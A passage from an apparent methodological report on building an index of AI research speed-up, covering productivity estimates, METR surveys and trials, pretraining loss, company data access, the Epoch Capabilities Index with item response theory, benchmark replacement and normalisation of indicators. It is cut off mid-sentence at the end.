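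Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In his simplest model, research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and writing, and AI helps only with the code. If *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, their total output grows by a factor of

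*U* = *M*^*β*

With *β* at one half, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and *U* is 2.75. If code can replace most other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made it about four times faster, and *U* is 3.07. These values are close partly by luck, because the effect of substitution in Kwa's equations almost cancels out when *M* is near 7.4. The effect would return if code output kept growing.

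The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa sets it at one half for simplicity, but the formula gives 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times wordier, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Staff may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, or write more code because coding has become fun. After considering all this, Kwa reaches a central estimate of about 2.5. One reader was more doubtful, replying that faster coding had let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

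Some of these problems are less serious for an index, which depends more on changes than on levels. Code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If wordiness inflated all three figures by the same factor, it would not affect the growth rate between them. Kwa thinks wordiness explains little of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025.

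### Surveys and trials

Surveys are cheaper, and outsiders can run them. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and about the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

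METR is wary of these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It looked into seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had previously overestimated AI's help.

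Company surveys have been weaker evidence. By METR's count, Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos was a 130-person Slack poll. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Differences in wording also make it risky to join such polls into a series. Anthropic's staff put their median gain at 4 in March 2026, while the informal polls about its best internal model gave about 12. Joining the two would show an apparent tripling, with no way to tell how much of it came from the change in questions.

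Controlled trials avoid relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This was partly because they were inexperienced with AI, and the tools have improved greatly since then. The result is therefore better evidence of how reliable self-reports are than of how useful AI is now.

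METR ran another trial in late 2025 but did not consider the result reliable, because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. This reluctance biases the measured effect towards zero. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will show no gain. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

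### Why the estimates disagree

The three methods would disagree even if everyone measured perfectly. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, and keeps that split after AI makes coding eight times faster. Code output rises eightfold. The week's work would have taken 180 hours without AI, so the researcher would correctly report a 4.5-fold speedup. In Kwa's simplest model, the value of the work rises 2.83-fold. A trial that used the researcher's old tasks would find that 40 hours of work now takes 22.5, a 1.78-fold speedup.

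Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because the result depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. People do more of the tasks that have become easier, so measures based on their current tasks show the largest gains.

| Method | Source and date | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Quantity of code | 8 times the earlier rate | Counts wordy and low-value code |
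| Inference from code | Kwa, 2026 | Value of a researcher's output | About 2.5 times | Depends on time once spent coding |
| Survey, speed | METR, early 2026 | Time the same tasks would have taken | 3 times | Includes tasks not worth doing by hand |
| Survey, value | METR, early 2026 | Value of the work | 1.4 to 2 times | Hard for respondents to judge |
| Controlled trial | METR, early 2025 | Time per task | About 20% slower | Sixteen developers, old tools |

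All these figures describe people's productivity, and in Cotra's model overall progress speeds up by much less. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times faster, and a 3.5-fold gain doubles its speed. The index should therefore include productivity as one component but never report it as the research speed-up.

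### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, the gain from better methods, is closer to the actual output of research. Analysts usually express it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI's later *Rosetta Stone* paper put the fall at around six-fold a year, which is above that range. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the older one covers earlier models and measures performance by how well they predict text.

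Errors in compute estimates cause much of the uncertainty. Suppose two models released a year apart have the same score, and the newer one appears to have used a sixth of the compute. If each compute figure is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The true efficiency gain could easily be anywhere from 2-fold to 16-fold. Averaging over many pairs of models narrows this range but takes longer, and an index needs to detect changes within months.

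Algorithmic progress also overlaps with the other indicators. Analysts calculate it from benchmark scores and compute, so adding it to an index that already contains both would count the same information twice. It also can't be calculated until the benchmark scores are available.

Companies can see improvement sooner by watching pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. If *p*(*i*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *n* tokens is

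*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*i*)

A model has a loss of 2.08 if it gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, and 1.39 if it gives each a probability of one in four. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

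Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If updated monthly, loss could be an excellent leading indicator. However, it does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss also depends on which text a company uses and how it splits that text into tokens, so a builder should compare each company's loss only with its own past values.

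### Access to company data

The automation index, the code figures and the loss curves are public only because a company chose to release them. Giving outside evaluators close access does not solve this problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, interviewed about 15 employees, and then estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found especially informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the calculation. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had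 made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing figures. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor measures such as the automation index. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies and third parties to track, including how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital rather than labour. A summary of the paper suggests sharing the most sensitive metrics only with governments or auditors. An evaluator could then publish the growth rate of a confidential series without revealing its contents. The division of compute between uses may be the easiest internal figure to check, since Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI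 research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

An index builder has to plan for the possibility that a company stops publishing a series. Companies have most reason to withhold a figure when it becomes alarming or commercially valuable, which may be when research speeds up. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two series that grow by 2% and 6% a month, so the index grows by 4%. If the company behind the faster series stops publishing it, the index's growth drops to 2% and appears to show a slowdown.

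The simplest protection is to publish a second version of the index without company data from the start, so readers can see how much the index depends on that data. The builder should also decide in advance how to handle missing data. For example, the index could estimate a missing series from its own past values for up to three months, then drop it and mark the break.

Some substitutes can be collected without a company's permission. Anyone can count the changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool with public source code, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports evidence from Codex that AI is speeding up its development. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would give a series in which each person's tendency to exaggerate partly cancels out.

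For a first index, the best research components are the average rating from Anthropic's automation index and a repeated survey about the value of people's work. Code output per person could be added if Anthropic publishes it regularly. Until other developers release comparable figures, Anthropic's data can show a research speed-up only at that company.

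## Combining benchmark scores into one capability series

Benchmark scores cover models from nearly every developer, and anyone with access to a model can test it. These scores are the best public record of frontier capability, although they exclude unreleased models. It is hard to combine hundreds of scores on dozens of tests into one series that stays comparable for years.

### Why a single benchmark is not enough

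Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of high-school competition problems. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder. GSM8K had room for only 8 more points after GPT-4, so it would not have measured most of the progress between the two models.

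Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve this, because few models have scores on the same ones. Developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and hardly anyone runs new benchmarks on old models. The dataset behind the original Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations. In a plain average, a strong model tested only on hard benchmarks could rank below a weak one tested only on easy benchmarks.

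### Item response theory

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. An item is a single question. In the standard form, which Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, apply to language models, the probability of a correct answer is

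*p* = 1 / [1 + e^(−*α* × (*θ* − *δ*))]

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *δ* is the item's difficulty, and *α* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If *α* is 1, it rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Each extra unit adds less, so scores on a nearly saturated test give little information about differences in ability.

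The theory can be used to compare two models that have no test in common if a third model shares a test with each. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. Model C scores 50% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If *α* is 1 for both tests, C's scores put the hard test one unit above the easy one. B's 50% puts it level with the hard test, and A's 73% puts it one unit above the easy test, so A and B are equally capable even though A's score is 23 points higher.

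### How the ECI works

The ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In the version that Epoch AI now uses, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / [1 + e^(−*α*(*b*) × [*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)])]

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a shallow slope, because models keep gaining points on it over a wide range of capability.

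Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slopes gives 0.368 and 0.966, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The table adds the scores the formula implies for the two highest-rated models of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

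| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Expected score at 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 well, but it would put the two leading models only half a percentage point apart, while WeirdML still separates them by about four points. An index needs some benchmarks with shallow slopes and a steady supply of harder ones.

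Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. The original dataset required estimates of 179 capabilities, plus a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. That made 255 unknowns, with about five scores per unknown. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores, and a builder can compare the ECI with compute without circularity.

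The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the gaps between them, so the expected scores would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the expected scores unchanged. Two numbers therefore have to be set by convention, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. The Epoch AI paper that introduced the method gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

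### The Bayesian version

The original method used least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates among the reasons for the change. The error bars in the original paper showed how far a capability estimate could move before the total error rose by 5%, an arbitrary cut-off.

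The new model also treats noise more realistically. Least squares counts a 5-point miss the same whether the expected score is 50% or 97%. The Bayesian model instead gives each benchmark its own noise level *s*(*b*) and assumes that a score with expected value *μ* has a standard deviation of

2 × *s*(*b*) × √[*μ* × (1 − *μ*)]

If *s*(*b*) is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. The model also estimates how much slopes and noise levels typically vary between benchmarks, so results from other benchmarks inform its estimates for those with few results.

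The new version can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Claude Fable 5.1. An index builder could use the same method to calculate the probability that a new model has really set a record. Switching to the new version changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

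The new formula cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. The results are sensitive to this choice (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% implies 44 points. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the choice matters most for frontier models, which an index is meant to track.

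A model gets an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which limits this problem. The rule could also delay the index, because a very strong model can't get an ECI until someone has tested it on four benchmarks where it scores below 90%.

### How well the ECI fits the evidence

The original paper measured fit with *R*², the share of the variation in actual scores that its predictions explain. The average *R*² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fit is good for a method that describes each model with a single number, but the test is lenient because the method used the same scores to estimate those numbers.

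A comparison with METR's time horizon is more independent. Epoch AI took the models for which METR had published a time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for testing. The *R*² was 0.85. It was 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher *R*², 0.97, but it was based on only about ten models.

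The result shows that the ECI summarises progress better than most single benchmarks do. It is weaker evidence that the two measures would speed up together, because both have risen steadily and would correlate anyway. The time horizon also doesn't track difficulty evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would appear to speed up as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

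For the same reason, any fixed conversion between the two measures is unreliable. At the ECI's launch, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would have doubled about every 95 days, compared with every 129 days in METR's trend.

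### Duplicate tests and new tests

The fit treats every score as separate evidence, so a benchmark gains influence if its publisher reports it in two parts. If a model's scores on four equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 140, 140, 140 and 160, with the last from a coding test, its estimate would be about 145. If the publisher splits the coding test into halves and the model does equally well on both, the estimate rises to 148. The range of uncertainty also narrows, although the split adds no new information. Several similar coding tests from different publishers would have much the same effect, so a builder should look for near-duplicates before fitting the model and count each set as one benchmark.

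Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are prone to a different error. When even the best models score close to zero, the results fit a very hard benchmark with a shallow slope about as well as a moderately hard one with a steep slope. If a model with a capability score of 150 gets 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 169 if the slope is 0.21, but about 199 if the slope is 0.08. Epoch AI thinks its original difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high.

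Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty could create a false acceleration in the series. The first model to score well on the benchmark will get an inflated capability estimate, and both estimates will fall once more models have taken the test. A chart drawn before then would show a jump that later disappears. The builder can reduce this risk by leaving a benchmark out until several models have scored above 10% on it.

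### When one number hides different skills

Using a single score means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. The original paper found exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google more for images.

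Specialisation matters for an index of research speed, because a model could improve greatly at AI research without improving at everything else. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. A domain score needs only two benchmarks on which the model scores between 5% and 95%, so a flaw in any one test affects it more.

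Multidimensional item response theory goes further and estimates several abilities for each model. With two abilities, the formula becomes

*p* = 1 / [1 + e^(−*α* × (*k*₁ × *θ*₁ + *k*₂ × *θ*₂ − *δ*))]

The loadings *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much the item depends on each ability. Krumdick and colleagues used a variant that keeps one general ability for every item and adds several narrower ones. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions, then tested how well they could predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted. Given the new model's answers to only 16 questions, their predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. This was more accurate than the one-dimensional version, which is good evidence that the extra abilities are real. However, the main experiments left out reasoning models, which now make up the frontier.

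Estimating the extra abilities also takes far more data. Krumdick and colleagues had an answer from every model to every question. With four abilities for each of its 179 models, Epoch AI would have had to estimate 716 abilities from 1,324 scores, fewer than two scores per ability. Different sets of abilities can also fit the same scores equally well, so the ability called "coding" in one edition might not be the same ability in the next.

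Even with several dimensions, the formula above lets enough coding ability make up for a complete lack of judgement. Some research projects need both. An AI model with a 98% chance of writing the code correctly and a 12% chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment would succeed at such a project about 12% of the time. Statistical models that multiply the probabilities in this way, called non-compensatory models, are harder to fit. For a first index, reporting the general ECI alongside the software engineering score is more practical than fitting a full multidimensional model.

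### METR's capability index

METR published its own capability index, the MCI, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the index within a wider study of how well models can do work relevant to speeding up AI research. This focus is closer to the target of a research speed-up than the general ECI is, but the study covers only public models.

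The same study added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

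Most benchmarks contain checkable tasks, partly because they are easier to score. A series built only from such tasks could rise quickly while models remained poor at choosing what to research. Adding judgement tasks would help, but a test on which every model gets zero cannot show progress. METR would need finer grades than "useful" and "not useful" to see whether the designs were getting better.

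### Replacing benchmarks without breaking the series

Every index of AI capability has to replace its tests, which can easily break the series, as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows. The index is a weighted average, so every model needs a score on every test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, in four groups weighted 25% each.

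The index has changed repeatedly. When version 4.0 replaced saturated tests, the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, so a series joining the two versions would show the frontier dropping by almost a third. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and the AI models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed. The fifth version changed the set of tests again. For example, Artificial Analysis now reports GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work included in version 4.1, separately from the index.

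One of the nine tests uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and shift as new competitors arrive. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index. This keeps old totals stable, but models that entered months apart have ratings based on different sets of comparisons. The live ratings keep changing, so the published category scores may not average to the official total, as Raschka notes. A shift of 100 Elo points would change the total by only 0.75.

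To join two versions of an average, someone has to score the same models on both. Suppose one model gets 60 on the old version and 35 on the new, and another gets 70 and 48. The line through these points is

new score = 1.3 × old score − 43

An older model that scored 50 on the old version would then score 22 on the new one. A builder who had only the second model and scaled everything by 48/70 would estimate its new score as 34. Several models scored on both versions, spread over a wide range of capability, are therefore much better than one. Re-running old models costs money, and developers eventually withdraw them, so the builder has to collect these paired scores when the new version comes out.

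The ECI works better because old benchmarks stay in the fit and models can skip tests. It still needs models with scores on both older and newer tests to connect one generation of tests to the next. In the data that Epoch AI published for GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, only five models have scores on both of the first two. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, ranges in which neither test measures capability well. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty have to connect them, and every weak link adds some error to comparisons between old and new models.

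### Refitting old scores

Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, new results can change the scores of old models. An edition from late 2025 put GPT-4 at 126 and OpenAI's o3 at 144, a gap of about 19 points before rounding. Later figures put o3 at 147, and GPT-4 is now at 122, a gap of 25, although neither model had changed. Part of the difference may come from Epoch AI now combining results from different settings of the same model, which the earlier edition scored separately.

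The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a 6-point revision equals about five months of progress. Combining GPT-4's score from the old edition with o3's from the new one would give a gap of 21 points, which appears in neither edition. All the scores in a growth calculation should come from the same edition.

The alternative is to freeze the difficulties and slopes of existing benchmarks and estimate only the capabilities of new models. This keeps old scores fixed, but it also preserves old mistakes, including inflated difficulties. As a compromise based on the Conference Board's practice for its leading index, the builder could freeze the values for a year, then refit everything on a fixed date and keep the old edition.

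### Training to the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar problems, without making the model much better at anything else. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report bad scores as well as good ones.

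Unusual scores can help identify which results to investigate. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 66% on GSM8K, while Llama 2-13B, a 2023 model with almost the same ECI, scored 34%. The newer model may have trained on problems like those in GSM8K, or it may be better at mathematics than at other things. Testing it on new, similar questions would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned the original questions would do much worse on the new ones.

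A change in how much developers train to the test is the danger for an index. A sudden increase would make the capability series appear to accelerate, whereas if the practice added the same number of ECI points to every score each year, the growth rate would be too high but steady. Private tests are the best protection, and Artificial Analysis already uses one, a set of 657 unpublished office-automation tasks. A builder could calculate the series once with all benchmarks and once with only private ones, and distrust any acceleration that appears only in the first.

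The ECI can be used either to date the research speed-up or as one of the components that predict it. It should not be used for both, because the composite index would then be predicting the ECI partly from the ECI itself.

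## Putting unlike indicators on a common scale

Chip sales are reported in H100-equivalents, capital spending in dollars, Anthropic's automation ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, and capability in ECI points. Anyone building the index has to convert these indicators to a common scale before averaging them, and the choice of conversion can determine whether the index shows an acceleration.

### Four methods of normalisation

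The OECD handbook lists nine methods of normalisation, most of them for comparing countries. Four are easy to adapt to a series *x*(*t*) that a builder follows through time:

z-score: *z*(*t*) = [*x*(*t*) − *m*] / *s*

minimum to maximum: *I*(*t*) = [*x*(*t*) − min] / [max − min]

ratio to a base period: *R*(*t*) = 100 × *x*(*t*) / *x*(0)

rank: *K*(*t*) = number of dates with a value no higher than *x*(*t*)

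Here *m* is the mean of the series, *s* is its standard deviation, and *x*(0) is its value in the base period. The table applies the four formulas to a series that doubles every year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| z-score | −0.95 | −0.77 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 1.80 |
| Minimum to maximum | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Ratio to year 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
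| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Ranking limits the effect of outliers but discards the size of each step. Any series that rises every year gets the ranks 1 to 5, no matter how fast it rises. The other three methods preserve the shape of the curve and change only its zero and unit.

Minimum-to-maximum scaling and z-scores both work badly on a series that always rises. The latest value is always the maximum, so minimum-to-maximum scaling gives it a 1 at every update. If the series rises in a straight line for 24 months, its last z-score is 1.66 whether it gains 1 unit a month or 100, because a steeper line also has a larger standard deviation.

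The minimum-to-maximum method can also magnify noise, since it stretches every series to the same range. An interest rate that fluctuated between 2.3% and 2.5% would count as much as a tenfold rise in chip sales.

Dividing each series by its base-period value preserves growth, but the fastest series soon dominates the total. If one series grows five-fold a year and another 2.5-fold, the first accounts for 89% of their sum after three years. Ratios also require a true zero, which the ECI lacks, so the percentage gap between two models depends on the scale used. GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 on the scale in Epoch AI's original paper and 23% higher on the current one. It is therefore better to calculate each series' growth rate first and then normalise the rates.

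### Logarithms, growth rates and trends

A series that goes from 10 to 20 to 40 accelerates in levels but not in base-2 logarithms, which rise by one each time. A series can even accelerate in levels while slowing down in logarithms. One that goes from 10 to 18 to 30 gains 8 and then 12, but its growth rate falls from 80% to 67%.

Logarithms suit quantities that have a true zero and tend to grow in proportion to their size, such as chip sales. The change in the logarithm,

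*g*(*t*) = log₂ *x*(*t*) − log₂ *x*(*t* − 1),

is the number of doublings per period. Growth of five-fold a year is 2.32 doublings. Constant errors drop out of this formula.

Random errors become more serious, however. If each logarithm has an independent error of typical size *e*, the error in the growth rate is about 1.4*e*, and the error in the change of the growth rate is about 2.4*e*. Estimates of training compute are typically wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. A change in the yearly growth of compute, calculated from single models, would therefore be uncertain by about 2.4 doublings, which is more than the trend's entire yearly growth. Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the signal. After a sudden change of pace, a twelve-month growth rate takes six months to move halfway to its new value.

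Detrending a series, or subtracting its trend, is simpler with a straight line in logarithms than with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. The deviation is then

*d*(*t*) = log₂ *x*(*t*) − (*a* + *b* × *t*)

For AI, the builder should estimate *a* and *b* from a fixed base period and not update them, because re-estimating the trend would hide a lasting change of pace. Suppose a series used to double every six months and now doubles every three. After a year at the new pace it is at four times its old trend, and the gap keeps widening. But with a fixed trend, the effect of an error in the slope also grows over time. If *b* is too low by 0.2 doublings a year, the series will be 0.6 doublings above its trend after three years, even without any acceleration.

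### Hindsight and the latest date

Scaling a series with a mean or maximum that nobody knew at the time can distort a test of its past signals. In the table, year 3 has a z-score of −0.40, calculated from all five years. In year 3, with only the values 10, 20 and 40, the z-score would have been +1.34. A rule that signals above 1 would therefore have signalled in year 3, but the chart drawn in year 5 shows no signal until year 5. With other data, the same mistake can create a signal that nobody could have seen at the time.

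The remedy is to take the mean and standard deviation from a base period that ends before the test begins, and never update them. The OECD formula for the minimum-to-maximum method similarly fixes the range at a reference date, so later values can go above 1.

Smoothing causes a different error, which is worst at the latest date. Suppose monthly growth is 4% until May and 8% from June onwards. A centred five-month average for June covers April to August and comes to 6.4%, but in June the data for July and August don't exist yet. If the builder averages the latest five months instead, June's figure is 4.8%, and the builder will later revise it up to 6.4%. If the builder assumes that July and August will repeat June's 8%, the first figure is already 6.4%, but the builder will have to revise it down to 4.8% if growth returns to 4% in those months.

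The Hodrick–Prescott filter has the same problem. With the usual setting for quarterly data (λ = 1,600), an observation in the middle of a long series has a weight of about 6% in its own trend value, while the latest observation has a weight of about 20%. An unusual final quarter therefore pulls the trend towards itself and makes the deviation look too small. Readers of a leading index care most about the latest figure, so a builder should smooth using only past data, even though this adds a delay.

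### Whether AI capability has equal steps

Growth rates are meaningful only if a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 10 degrees as at 30. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

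The ECI converts scores into capability with a logistic curve, which appears to solve this, but the choice of curve determines the size of each step. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. The data can hardly settle which is right. Lewis notes that both fitted about equally well in Epoch AI's original paper, with *R*² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

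He considers this a fairly minor problem, because most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. His more serious objection is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. This assumption allows the method to separate progress in the models from changes in the tests. Without it, only the order of the models is certain.

Benchmark design could then produce an apparent acceleration. Suppose a new benchmark's true slope is 0.15 but its fitted slope is 0.10. A model that improves by 10 points will gain 1.5 units on the logistic scale, which the fit will convert to 15 points, so progress will seem 50% faster than it is. An error in the other direction would hide a real acceleration.

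Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when the ECI and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared around that time, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. METR's tasks also changed, because its set joins very short software tasks to longer ones, and progress speeds up near the join. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look like an acceleration. The two measures would then share an error and would not confirm each other.

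The evidence for this is suggestive at best. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation predicts. But the ECI estimates the slopes to correct for them, so steeper benchmarks distort it only if the correction fails. Lewis says his analysis is far from conclusive. Reasoning models could also have caused a real acceleration on exactly the tasks the new benchmarks test.

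### Why one chart is straight and the other exponential

The ECI has risen in something close to a straight line, while time horizons have risen exponentially. Yet the formulas behind them are nearly the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the probability that a model completes a task as

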